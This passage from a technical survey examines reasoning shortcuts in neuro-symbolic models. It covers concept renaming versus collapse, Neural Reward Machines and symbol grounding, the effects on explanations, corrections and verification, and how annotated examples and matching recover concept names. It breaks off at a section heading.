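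An experiment by Marconato and colleagues on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, provides some indirect evidence. DeepProbLog worked from image features extracted by a pretrained network, and training it on full concept annotations instead of answers raised the concept F1 from 39.4 to 60.3 out of 100. The features therefore contained concept information that was missing or misnamed in the outputs of the model trained on answers. But training on answers did not change these features, so the comparison does not show what happens in the layers that this training did change.

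*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* does examine the hidden layers of trained networks. It uses TCAV, which looks for a direction in a layer that corresponds to a given concept, to read concepts from the ordinary network and the one based on CLIP. In the traffic scenes, their collapse scores were 0.43 and 0.23, lower than DeepProbLog's 0.86. However, their concepts were no more accurate, and the paper warns that noise from TCAV may have lowered the collapse scores. These networks also had no concept outputs that could collapse during training, so they reveal little about a neural-symbolic model that has lost a distinction.

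A more direct test would be to freeze an extractor that has collapsed on sum parity and train a simple classifier to recognize all ten digits from its last hidden layer. The same should be done with an untrained network of the same design, because even random layers preserve much of the image of a digit. If the classifier did worse on the collapsed extractor, training would have weakened the distinctions between digits inside the network as well as at its output. If it did equally well, replacing the last layer would probably be enough to repair the model.

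## Do shortcuts hurt reinforcement-learning agents?

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A shortcut that gives the right rewards in every situation does not harm an agent that learns a single task, whether the shortcut renames concepts or merges them. Problems arise when someone reuses the concepts for another task. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues also conclude that single-task agents are unharmed, but they attribute this to the absence of collapse. That explanation does not hold for any of the eight tasks in the experiments they describe.

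### A task that extends over time

Suppose an agent moves around a grid that contains a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. It has to reach the pickaxe and the gem in either order, then the door, without ever stepping on lava. An image of the grid shows where the agent is but not which items it has already reached, so the agent needs memory.

An automaton can provide this memory. It has a fixed number of states, reads one symbol at each time step and changes state accordingly. Here the symbol is whatever the agent's current cell contains. The table shows the next state for each symbol.

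| Current state | Pickaxe | Gem | Door | Lava | Empty cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing reached | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1: pickaxe reached | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2: gem reached | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3: both reached | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4: task complete | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5: failed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Engineers usually write such tasks in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. Software then translates the formula into an automaton. A reward machine is an automaton that also assigns a reward to each state. The reward can grow as the agent gets closer to completing the task. States 1 and 2 then have the same reward, because both are two items away from completion.

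An ordinary reward machine works only if someone supplies a function that turns images into symbols.

### Neural Reward Machines

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) replaces this function with a neural network, the symbol grounder, which learns from rewards which symbol each image shows. The grounder is a concept extractor with a single concept, the content of the current cell. The automaton serves as the rules, and the sequence of rewards serves as the answer. The same grounder processes every time step, so it is a shared extractor and cannot learn an entangled remapping.

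At each time step t, the model calculates

pₜ = sg(sₜ)

qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] (qₜ₋₁ Mᵢ)

rₜ = qₜ R.

Here sₜ is the image, sg is the grounder, pₜ lists the probability of each symbol, and qₜ lists the probability of each automaton state. The matrix Mᵢ contains the transitions for symbol i, and R contains the reward of each state. The model works out where the automaton would go for each possible symbol and averages the results, weighted by each symbol's probability. It then converts the state probabilities into reward probabilities.

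For example, suppose the automaton starts in state 0 and the agent steps onto the pickaxe. The grounder gives "pickaxe" a probability of 0.7, "gem" 0.2 and "empty cell" 0.1. The automaton therefore moves to state 1 with probability 0.7, moves to state 2 with probability 0.2, and stays in state 0 with probability 0.1. Since states 1 and 2 have the same reward, the model gives the observed reward a probability of 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Training can raise this probability by making either "pickaxe" or "gem" more probable, so this step alone is not enough to determine which name is right.

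The next item does provide some information. If the agent steps onto the gem and the grounder gives "gem" a probability of 0.8 and "pickaxe" 0.1, the probability of state 3 is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the grounder had read both items as a pickaxe, the automaton would have stayed in state 1 and the predicted reward would have been wrong. The grounder therefore has to tell the two items apart to predict the rewards, but it doesn't have to name them correctly.

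The agent chooses its actions based on the image and qₜ. It records the images and rewards of each episode, and every 120 episodes the grounder trains on these records to make the observed rewards more probable. Umili and colleagues found that rewarding only completion gives the grounder too little information, because unsuccessful episodes then provide no feedback, so they also reward partial progress.

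Umili and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks in a grid world, with either the agent's coordinates or a 64 × 64 image as input. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with five random seeds per task. They compared their agents with recurrent-network agents, which have to build their own memory from experience, and with agents using a reward machine given the true symbols. Their agents earned rewards close to those of the agents with the true symbols, especially when the input was coordinates. The recurrent agents generally did much worse and often settled early on a poor strategy, particularly in tasks with items to avoid. Part of this advantage comes from knowing the task through an automaton, since the recurrent agents received only rewards.

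### Ungroundable symbols and unremovable shortcuts

A symbol is ungroundable if the task's formula cannot determine its name. Formally, a symbol p is ungroundable through a formula φ if there is a map α from symbols to symbols such that α(p) ≠ p and applying α to φ's input symbols does not change φ's meaning. In the task above, the pickaxe and the gem are ungroundable because they can swap names, but the door, the lava and the empty cell are groundable.

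An unremovable shortcut is a reasoning shortcut that gives the right rewards for every possible sequence of symbols, so more episodes cannot rule it out. A sequence can be arbitrarily long, so one cannot simply test them all. Umili and colleagues solve this problem with an algorithm that tests only sequences that could still reveal an error:

1. List all maps from symbols to symbols. Five symbols give 5⁵ = 3,125 maps. Give each map a test set that contains every sequence of length one.
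2. Run the automaton on each test sequence and on the version that the map produces. If the rewards differ at any step, delete the map. This deletion is final, because longer sequences can only rule out more maps.
3. Extend the test sequences of the remaining maps by one symbol. Skip a sequence if both versions have reached states that no symbol can leave, such as failure. Also skip a symbol if it would change the state in neither version.
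4. Repeat the last two steps until there are no new sequences to test. The remaining maps are the identity and the unremovable shortcuts.

In the example task, if failure has its own reward, sequences of length one reduce the 3,125 maps to 16. Lava must keep its name because it causes immediate failure. The pickaxe and the gem can each take either of their two names. So can the door and the empty cell, because neither changes anything at the start. The sequence "pickaxe, gem" eliminates the eight maps that merge those two items. Sequences of length three, such as "pickaxe, gem, door", distinguish the door from the empty cell, leaving only the identity and the swap of pickaxe and gem.

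The stopping rule suits tasks like these, where the automaton never returns to a state it has left. If a symbol moved the automaton back and forth between two states, the test sequences as described would grow forever. Keeping a list of the pairs of states already compared would solve this, because the number of pairs is finite.

For the eight tasks, the algorithm took 0.2 to 1.0 seconds. A brute-force program that checked every map for logical equivalence took 214 to 668 seconds, so the algorithm was about 650 to 2,400 times faster.

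### Do the shortcuts only rename?

Marconato and colleagues describe the shortcuts in these tasks as "only concept renamings" that cause no collapse. They conclude that the agent still distinguishes all concepts relevant to its task, although it may have swapped some of them.

Published counts for the eight tasks make this claim testable. Each task has five symbols, a to e, and the agent reads exactly one at each step. The first column of numbers comes from Umili and colleagues and includes the identity map. The division into one-to-one maps and collapses follows from the formulas.

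| Task | Correct maps | One-to-one, including the identity | Collapses | Symbols that can merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b | 54 | 12 | 42 | c, d, e |
| Visit a, b and c | 24 | 12 | 12 | d, e |
| Visit a, then b | 27 | 6 | 21 | c, d, e |
| Visit a, then b; also visit c | 4 | 2 | 2 | d, e |
| Visit a and b; avoid c | 8 | 4 | 4 | d, e |
| Visit a and b; avoid c and d | 8 | 4 | 4 | c, d |
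| Visit a, then b; avoid c | 4 | 2 | 2 | d, e |
| Visit a, then b; avoid c and d | 4 | 2 | 2 | c, d |

For the first task, a and b can keep their names or swap them, and each of the other three symbols can take any of the three remaining names. This gives 2 × 3³ = 54 maps, of which 2 × 3! = 12 are one-to-one.

All eight tasks allow collapse. Of the 133 correct maps in the table, 89 merge symbols. The overview calls the number of shortcuts "extremely high", while Umili and colleagues call it "relatively low". "Relatively low" fits better, since no task has more than 54 correct maps out of 3,125 possible ones.

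If the automaton has no redundant states, two symbols can merge exactly when their columns in its table are identical. This is the condition of interchangeable values from the discussion of shared extractors. The columns for the pickaxe and the gem differ, so these items cannot merge. They can still swap names, because the table stays the same when their columns are swapped and states 1 and 2 are swapped as well.

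If the agent must also avoid fire, the columns for lava and fire are identical. The grounder can label both as lava, label both as fire, swap them or label them correctly. It can also swap the pickaxe and the gem, which gives eight correct maps in total, four of which are collapses.

For tasks of the types in the table, the claim that shortcuts only rename therefore holds if there is at most one item to avoid and at most one symbol that the formula does not mention. The overview's example, the pickaxe, gem, door and lava task, meets this condition if the rest of the grid is empty. Its only shortcut is the swap. A weaker claim, that symbols mentioned in the formula never merge with each other, holds for six of the eight tasks and fails for the two that have two items to avoid.

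The mistake may come from different uses of the word "renaming". Umili and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as "a renaming of symbols", but their formula allows any function from symbols to symbols, including functions that merge them.

### Why collapse does not harm a single task

The conclusion that single-task agents are unharmed still holds for unremovable shortcuts. Let x be the true sequence of symbols so far and y any possible continuation. An unremovable shortcut α gives the right rewards for x followed by y. After reading α(x), the agent's automaton is in a state from which it can calculate all future rewards correctly by reading α(y). Two histories that lead to the same tracked state therefore have the same future rewards, as long as the agent sees the same things from then on.

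The tracked state thus contains everything the agent needs to remember about the past. The state may have the wrong name, such as "pickaxe reached" when the agent has reached the gem, but it is just as useful as a memory. The argument does not require α to be one-to-one, so it also covers an agent that has merged lava with fire. The agent also sees the image and does not need the symbols to navigate the grid.

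The argument does not cover shortcuts that are correct only for the sequences the agent has experienced so far. If the agent has never stepped on lava, for instance, the grounder could classify lava as an empty cell. This error is easier to correct than in a model with a fixed training set. If the agent steps on lava later in training, it receives the reward for failure, and the grounder's next update uses that episode. The risk remains if training stops before the agent has explored enough.

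The experiments are consistent with this argument but do not test it separately. Umili and colleagues report their agents' rewards but not which map each grounder learned. One could test the argument directly by sorting trained agents into those with correct, renamed and merged symbols and comparing their rewards.

### Learning the automaton too

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025), the agent no longer receives the automaton but learns its transitions and rewards along with the grounder. The user sets only the number of symbols and states. To push the model toward definite transitions, Dewidar and Umili divide its scores by a temperature below 1 before converting them to probabilities.

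Dewidar and Umili used the same eight tasks and set the number of symbols to the true value of five. Their agents generally earned more reward than recurrent agents, with the largest advantage in tasks with items to avoid. They attribute this to the immediate negative reward for breaking a rule. Agents with 5 states earned almost the same rewards as agents with 30.

As in other models that learn their rules, renaming is not an error here, but collapse is still possible. None of the eight tasks needs all five symbols. For example, the model needs only one symbol for a, one for b and one for everything else when the task is to visit a and b. Setting the number of symbols to five therefore does not guarantee that the grounder distinguishes all five.

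Marconato and colleagues mention related work by Umili and Capobianco that uses shortcut detection to reduce the number of symbols and states in a learned automaton, which makes it easier to read. Their method is meant to merge symbols whose differences don't matter for the task.

### Reusing a grounder from one task

Suppose an engineer freezes a grounder that has learned the task "visit the pickaxe and the gem" and connects it to the automaton of a new task. The old task had 54 correct maps for the pickaxe, gem, door, lava and empty cell.

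If the new task is to visit the pickaxe and then the gem, 27 of these maps are still correct. The other 27 swap the two items, so the automaton would report success after the agent visited the gem and then the pickaxe.

If the new task is to reach both items and then the door while avoiding lava, only the identity and the simple swap are still correct. Of the other 52 maps, 18 label lava as an empty cell, so the automaton would not register a failure when the agent stepped on lava. Relabelling could repair the 12 one-to-one maps but not the other 42, because each of those merges at least two of the door, the lava and the empty cell, and the new task requires distinguishing all three.

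Marconato and colleagues warn that swapped symbols can harm transfer to several tasks. They cite *Compositional RL Agents That Follow Language Commands in Temporal Logic* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2021), which shows a way to transfer skills between tasks. The agents in that paper have no named symbols that could be swapped, so it does not show that a swap causes harm.

Kuo and colleagues had introduced the method a year earlier in *Encoding formulas as deep networks* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020). They trained a small recurrent network for each symbol and each logical operator. For a new formula, they connected these networks in the formula's tree structure, and the combined network chose the agent's actions. An automaton with access to the true symbols calculated the rewards during training, but no part of the network had to output a symbol.

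In a world similar to Minecraft, the agents carried out 73% of their 4,000 training formulas without error, 67% of new formulas of similar length, and 57% of formulas about twice as long. In a simpler test, where the agent only had to write a sequence of letters that satisfied a formula, the corresponding success rates were 97%, 90% and 39%. When the number of training formulas in the letter test was cut from 10,000 to 1,000, success on new formulas of similar length fell from 90% to 65%. The 2021 paper extended the method to a simulated robot arm that moves colored blocks.

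### Training one grounder on many tasks

A grounder with named symbols can also learn from many tasks at once. A shortcut must then give the right rewards for every task, which can leave very few possibilities. For example, "visit a, then b" and "visit c, then d" each have 27 correct maps, but only the identity is correct for both. The first task fixes the names of a and b, the second fixes c and d, and e cannot take any of those four names.

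*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 10,000 training formulas. Each formula has its own Neural Reward Machine, but all the machines share one grounder. While the agent acts, the grounder identifies the most probable symbol, and a program removes the parts of the formula that the agent has already satisfied. A second network encodes the remaining formula, and the agent uses this encoding and the image to choose its next action. The agent can therefore follow a formula that was not in the training set.

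The agent receives a reward of 1 for success, −1 for breaking a rule and 0 otherwise. Such sparse rewards were a problem when Umili and colleagues trained on single tasks, but training on many tasks provided enough information. Pannacci and colleagues also placed the items at random in every episode. With a fixed layout, as in the earlier experiments, the grounder would need to recognize only one image for each symbol.

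The table shows the average total reward over five seeds, with 1,000 test episodes per seed. A score of 1 means the agent always succeeded. The "Known symbols" agent receives the true symbols, and the third column of scores is for the method by Kuo and colleagues. The longer and more numerous sequences exceed any in the training formulas.

| World and type of task | Formulas | Learned symbols | Known symbols | Kuo and colleagues |
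|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, visits only | As in training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, visits only | Longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, visits only | More sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.842 |
| Grid, with an item to avoid | As in training | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid, with an item to avoid | Longer sequences | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| Grid, with an item to avoid | More sequences | 0.962 | 0.964 | −0.012 |
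| Continuous plane, visits only | As in training | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| Continuous plane, visits only | Longer sequences | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.805 |
| Continuous plane, visits only | More sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |

In the grid, having to learn the symbols barely reduced the agent's performance, even when test formulas had visit sequences of 15 items, compared with at most five in training. The grounder learned the symbols within the first million frames, about 5% of the training run. It learned faster in tasks with an item to avoid, because breaking the rule gave it an additional signal. Its accuracy was measured against the symbols' true names, so the high scores rule out both a systematic swap and a collapse.

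On the continuous plane, where the agent moves between colored circles, every method failed at tasks with a circle to avoid, including the one that gave the agent the true symbols. That agent scored 0.002 on formulas like those in training, and the agent that learned the symbols scored −0.008, although its grounder was more than 95% accurate. The main difficulty in these tasks was learning how to act rather than learning what the symbols meant.

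## Can people still understand a model with renamed or collapsed concepts?

People can understand a model that has renamed its concepts once they know the right names. Until then, its explanations are often false. Some outputs of a collapsed model stand for several situations, so even a correct translation of its explanations is vague. If the model also learns its rules, its concepts have no predefined names, so renaming them is not an error.

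### Explanations

A model with given rules explains a decision by listing the concepts that led to it. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light. A model that swaps these two concepts still decides correctly to stop, but its explanation lists a red light. Marconato and colleagues use this case in their overview to show how a shortcut misleads users. Someone who knows about the swap can read "red light" as "pedestrian", which makes the explanation true. The same translation works for counterfactual statements, so "without the red light, the car would have driven on" becomes "without the pedestrian, the car would have driven on".

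The model that outputs "red light" for every stop has no such translation. The most precise true reading of its output is "a red light, a pedestrian or both", which anyone who knows the traffic rule can already infer from the decision to stop. If the three reasons are equally common, naming the exact reason adds log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information to the decision, but this model's output adds none. The output of a model with a milder collapse, which merges only "red light" with "red light and pedestrian", still adds 0.92 bits.

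Before translation, the collapsed model may look more trustworthy than the renamed one. Its explanation is right for a red light alone, incomplete when a pedestrian is also present, and wrong only for a pedestrian alone. The renamed model swaps the two names, so its explanation is wrong whenever only one of the two is present. If most stops happen at red lights on otherwise clear roads, a user who checks a few explanations will soon notice the swap but may miss the collapse.

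### Correcting a concept

A person can overwrite a wrong concept value, and the rules then derive a new answer. Bortolotti and colleagues say that shortcuts damage this ability, among others. In the driving task, for example, a truthful correction can do harm.

For the earlier image with only a pedestrian, the model with swapped names outputs (1, 0), meaning a red light and no pedestrian. The user sees that there is no red light and changes the first value to 0. The output becomes (0, 0), so the correction changes the right decision to stop into a dangerous decision to drive on. The same happens with the model that outputs "red light" for every stop. Correcting both values would give (0, 1) and the right decision, but the user would then have done all the work of the concept extractor.

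Translation solves the problem for the renamed model. Suppose the road is clear and the model has mistaken a figure on a poster for a pedestrian. The translated output is "pedestrian, no red light". The user changes "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian", and the rules correctly give "go".

The collapsed model's output translates to "a red light, a pedestrian or both". Once the user rules out a pedestrian, there may still be a red light, or the road may be clear. The output does not determine which, so no answer follows from the rules until the user also checks the traffic light.

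### Proving that a car stops for pedestrians

Formal verification uses automated reasoning to prove that a system has a property for every possible input. To prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, an engineer needs a definition of "pedestrian" that a computer can apply to images. In neural-symbolic verification, as Marconato and colleagues describe it, a trained concept extractor, which may come from a third party, provides this definition. The proof then shows that the driving system stops whenever the extractor's "pedestrian" output is 1.

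If the extractor has swapped its concepts for pedestrians and red lights, a proof that the system always stops for pedestrians actually shows that it always stops at red lights. A system that stops at every red light but never for pedestrians would pass. The engineer can swap the two names and rerun the proof to check whether the system stops for pedestrians.

If the extractor outputs "red light" for every stop, its "pedestrian" output is never 1. The property then holds for every driving system, even one that never stops, because no input meets the condition. An engineer could also prove that the car never stops for pedestrians. The engineer could expose this failure by first checking whether any input makes the "pedestrian" output 1.

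If the extractor instead outputs "pedestrian" for every stop, the driving system must also stop at every red light to pass. Any system that passes is safe for pedestrians, but an ambulance that correctly crosses an empty junction at a red light fails. Relabelling cannot turn either collapsed extractor into a definition of "pedestrian". The engineer can prove only the stronger property that the car stops whenever it has any reason to.

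Even with a one-to-one extractor, the engineer has to work out the correct names from a sample of annotated images, whereas the proof covers all possible images. If the extractor behaves differently on unusual images, the proof still holds for the extractor's outputs but may not hold for real pedestrians.

### When the model learns its rules too

When a model learns its rules along with its concepts, Bortolotti and colleagues accept a renaming as long as the rules undo it. Their formal definition compares the learned rules β with the true rules β*. The model has the intended semantics if there are a permutation π of the k concepts and one-to-one functions ψ₁, …, ψₖ between values such that

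α(g) = ψ(P_π(g)) for every true concept vector g, and

β(c) = β*(P_π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))) for every output vector c.

Here P_π reorders the concepts according to π, and ψ applies a function ψᵢ to each concept. The first equation is the renaming formula in vector form, and the second describes rules that undo the renaming. Together they imply β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g, so the model also answers correctly on combinations that never occurred in training.

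For example, suppose a driving model's first concept is 1 when there is no pedestrian, and its second is 1 when there is a red light. Its learned rule is to go only if the first is 1 and the second is 0. This model has the intended semantics, although it has reordered the concepts and reversed the values of one. With the original rules, the same extractor would make the car stop on a clear road.

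### Joint reasoning shortcuts

A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that reaches the best possible training score without the intended semantics. Its concepts, its rules, or both may be wrong.

Bortolotti and colleagues give an example in which a model learns both the wrong concepts and the wrong rule. The task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, but the training data contain no pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. The model reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and its rule subtracts the second value from the first. The result is 0 (even) for two even or two odd digits and 1 (odd) for an odd digit followed by an even one, so the model answers every training pair correctly. For the missing pairs, the result is −1, which is not a valid answer.

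Learning the rules makes renaming harmless but allows many more collapses. Suppose the same task has only the digits 0, 1 and 2, a shared extractor and all nine pairs in the data. With given rules, six maps are correct, namely the identity, a renaming that swaps 0 and 2, and four collapses. If the model instead learns its rules as a table with nine entries, 198 combinations of map and table fit the data. Six of them have the intended semantics, one for each way of labelling the three digits. The other 192 merge 0 and 2, because there are six ways to choose one label for 0 and 2 and a different label for 1, and 2⁵ = 32 ways to fill the five table entries that training never reaches.

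#### A guarantee and its conditions

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that every model with the best possible training score has the intended semantics if two conditions hold. The task must have no deterministic joint shortcuts, which are those with definite concept outputs and definite rules, and the rules must satisfy a condition called extremality. The proof also relies on the usual assumptions that each input has one true concept vector and each vector has one right answer.

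Extremality means that a model must be less than fully confident in an answer when it splits probability between concept vectors that lead to different answers. Suppose one vector means "stop" and another means "go", and the extractor gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A probabilistic layer that is certain about each vector separately gives "stop" a probability of 0.7, which satisfies the condition. A layer that uses only the most probable vector would still give "stop" a probability of 1, which violates it. Removing the 0.3 would then not reduce the training loss, so a mixed shortcut could remain even if the task had no deterministic one.

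The first condition is hard to meet. If both the extractor and the rules are unrestricted, any permutation of whole concept vectors fits the data, because the rules can learn to undo it. Two binary concepts have 4! = 24 such permutations, and only eight, including the identity, treat each concept separately. The other 16 are entangled, so the condition fails even with complete data. Missing combinations also cause problems, because training never checks their entries in a learned table.

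Digit addition with a shared extractor and all 100 pairs meets the first condition. If the extractor merged two digits, the model would give the same answer to pairs with different sums, and exactly one table undoes each one-to-one relabelling.

### Finding the right names

Researchers name anonymous concepts by finding the best one-to-one matching between them and annotated concepts. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching without trying every permutation, and ten digits have 3,628,800 of them. Bortolotti and colleagues apply it to the correlations between learned and true concept values.

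To see when this works, suppose 100 annotated driving images contain 25 of each combination of red light and pedestrian. The table shows how often each model output equals each true concept for the renaming, the collapse and the entangled remapping whose truth tables appeared earlier. The four counts for each model form a 2×2 matrix.

| Model | Output 1 = red light | Output 1 = pedestrian | Output 2 = red light | Output 2 = pedestrian | Right values after matching |
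|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 of 200 |
| Collapse | 100 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 175 of 200 |
| Entangled remapping | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 of 200 |

For the renaming, the best matching assigns the name "pedestrian" to output 1 and "red light" to output 2, which makes every value correct. For the collapse and the entangled remapping, the original names are already the best ones, so matching does not correct any errors.

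Matching whole vectors distinguishes the entangled remapping from the collapse. It gives the right vector for all 100 images with the remapping, but for at most 75 with the collapse. A model can therefore do poorly when single concepts are matched, even if it has lost no information.

The Hungarian algorithm returns a matching even when no good one exists. If a model outputs one value for all even digits and another for all odd ones, the algorithm might match these values to the names "4" and "7". A user who sees only these names would misread most digits, so the names are of little use unless the user also sees the accuracy after matching.

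### How many annotated examples?

If a model has only renamed its concepts, a few examples can be enough to work out which concept is which. Suppose a model has 20 independent binary concepts that may have been reordered, and each may also have had its values flipped. Six well-chosen images are enough to identify all of them. Each concept produces a sequence of six zeros and ones over these images, and there are 2⁵ = 32 such sequences if a sequence and its flipped version count as the same. Five images would allow only 16, too few for 20 concepts. If the model had instead entangled the same concepts in an arbitrary way, describing the remapping could require a table with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows.

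Real outputs contain noise, and engineers cannot always choose ideal examples. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) calculate how many annotations are enough in a noisy setting. They assume that a network has already separated the concepts, so that each one depends on a single learned variable. Most of their variables are real numbers rather than discrete values. Their method predicts each concept from all the variables, with a penalty that favors using only one, and then finds the best overall matching between concepts and variables.

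With d concepts, the method finds the whole matching with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of annotated examples n satisfies

n ≥ 64c²σ² (p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E².

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the number of features the method computes from each variable, and c depends on how strongly the variables correlate. E is the permitted estimation error, which must be less than half the strength of the weakest true connection between a concept and its variable.

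The required number of examples grows only logarithmically with the number of concepts. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 concepts to 1,000 increases it by a factor of 1.8. The proof requires correlations between different variables to stay below 1/14, or about 0.07. Many real concepts would be more correlated than that, but in experiments the method also worked with much higher correlations.

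The table shows the share of variables that the linear version of the method matched to the wrong concept, for different numbers of annotated examples. DMS-VAE, iVAE and CITRIS-VAE are networks that learn the variables. The last column is R², the share of the variation in the true concept that the matched variable explains.

| Data and network | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | R² with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
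| Synthetic, DMS-VAE | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Synthetic, iVAE | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Images, CITRIS-VAE | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Images, iVAE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

On the synthetic data, 20 examples were enough to match DMS-VAE's variables to the right concepts, but iVAE still had some wrong matches after 1,000. With 10,000 examples, every iVAE variable had the right name, but the variables explained only 28% of the variation in the concepts. More annotations can identify the right name for a variable, but they don't make the variable measure the concept more accurately. The guarantee also doesn't cover collapsed concepts, because it assumes that the network has kept them separate.

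### Right concepts with wrong rules

A person who can read every concept correctly may still misunderstand the model if its learned rules are wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on the parity task with missing pairs by training a concept bottleneck model and evaluating it on the pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second.

Bortolotti and colleagues compared two kinds of additional supervision. Concept supervision gives the model the true digits of the training images. Rule supervision feeds true digits directly into the rules and trains them to give the right answer. The table shows F1 scores averaged over five runs. They scored the rules on the true digits, renamed according to the best matching.

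| Concept supervision | Rule supervision | Answers, familiar pairs | Rules, familiar pairs | Answers, new pairs | Rules, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Without supervision, the model got almost every new answer wrong, scoring 0.01. All the new pairs have an odd sum, so guessing would have been right about half the time. A score this low points to a systematic error, such as the subtraction rule described above.

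Rule supervision alone did not help, because rules that work for true digits are of little use if the extractor does not output digits. Concept supervision alone raised the score on new pairs to 0.40. The model could now learn to read the digits, but its training answers contained no information about an even digit followed by an odd one.

The model answered well on the new pairs only when it had both kinds of supervision. Bortolotti and colleagues describe supervising the rules on all possible digit pairs in a related test. If they did the same here, the rules had already received the right answers for the combinations missing from the images, which may partly explain the success. Even so, the rules scored only 0.69 on new pairs, with large differences between runs. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that this model still lacks the intended semantics, a problem that could not have been detected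 from its answers alone.

### Understandable to whom?

Even if a model's concepts match a list of true concepts one to one, people may not understand them. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that concepts are interpretable only if a particular person can use them to communicate with the model. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, while a patient may have no idea what it means. Annotations don't guarantee understanding either, because the annotators and the user may attach different meanings to the same word.

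The paper distinguishes alignment with a person's concepts from disentanglement, a weaker condition that requires each learned variable to depend on at most one true factor. Suppose a model records temperature in ten steps but numbers them in random order. Each number stands for exactly one range, so the model still distinguishes all ten steps. But a person who knows that 3 means "cold" and 4 means "hot" can't guess what 5 means and has to look up every value. The numbers would be much easier to learn if they were just in reverse order.

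The objection also applies in the other direction, because a collapsed model can be easy to understand. Suppose a parity model classifies each digit only as "even" or "odd" and has learned that the sum of two digits is odd when their two values differ. Once someone gives the values these names, the explanation is complete and arguably clearer than one that lists the digits. Under the definition by Bortolotti and colleagues, this model has a joint shortcut, because the true concepts are the ten digits. They acknowledge that a task may have several valid vocabularies at different levels of detail. If the intended vocabulary were "even" and "odd", the model would not have collapsed any concepts.

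This defence is harder to make when the rules are given, because the programmer has already named the values after digits. A user reads "4" when the model has only detected an even number. Renaming the output "even" would make it accurate, but users still couldn't tell from it which digit the model was shown.

### Symbol hallucinations

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* uses the term "symbol hallucination" for concepts that do not appear in the input but lead to the right answer. The paper reports this problem in networks trained with Scallop, a neural-symbolic programming language, and recommends prompted models as an alternative. Marconato and colleagues instead describe it in their overview as a problem of language models that users prompt for concepts and programs.

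The term covers not only reasoning shortcuts but also cases where the program is flawed and only wrong concepts produce the right answer. In one example, the task is to work out how two people are related from a text about their family. Google's Gemini model extracted the facts correctly, but the program could not derive an answer from them. The Scallop network invented the fact that Benjamin is the son of Timothy, and the program then gave the right answer.

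Another test used a decision tree to identify plants from the edge, shape and texture of their leaves in photographs. The researchers selected images that the Scallop model classified correctly and the system with Gemini did not, and asked people to judge the Scallop model's concepts. The participants considered 58.8% of its edge descriptions, 60.0% of its shape descriptions and 46.7% of its texture descriptions wrong. They hardly agreed with each other about texture, which suggests that people cannot reliably judge it from these photographs.

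These percentages apply only to cases where the other system failed, so they don't show how often trained models hallucinate concepts in general. The texture result also poses a problem for relabelling, because if people cannot tell from a photograph whether a leaf is smooth or glossy, their annotations cannot establish what the model's "smooth" means.

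## How can renaming and collapse be detected?

A model's answers alone reveal neither a renaming nor a collapse if the test uses the same combinations of concepts as the training data. If the concepts are annotated, one can tell the two apart by matching the model's concept outputs to the true concepts. A renamed model is fully accurate after this matching, but a collapsed one is not. Without annotations, disagreement between several trained models shows that a task permits shortcuts, but it often doesn't show which kind the models have learned. Software can also search for a task's shortcuts before training begins.

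### Why answers are not enough

New images of familiar combinations cannot expose a shortcut, and the model's confidence in its answers does not help either. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog had a calibration error of 0.02 for the sums but 0.69 for the digits. It was highly confident about its digits, although only about 43% of them were right.

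Testing a model on new combinations can expose a shortcut. All three methods in this experiment got almost no sums right on pairs of digits missing from training. But such a failure does not show whether the model has renamed or collapsed its concepts. In the ambulance example, the model that swaps its concepts and the model that merges everything into "red light" both drive towards a pedestrian.

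### Measuring annotated concepts

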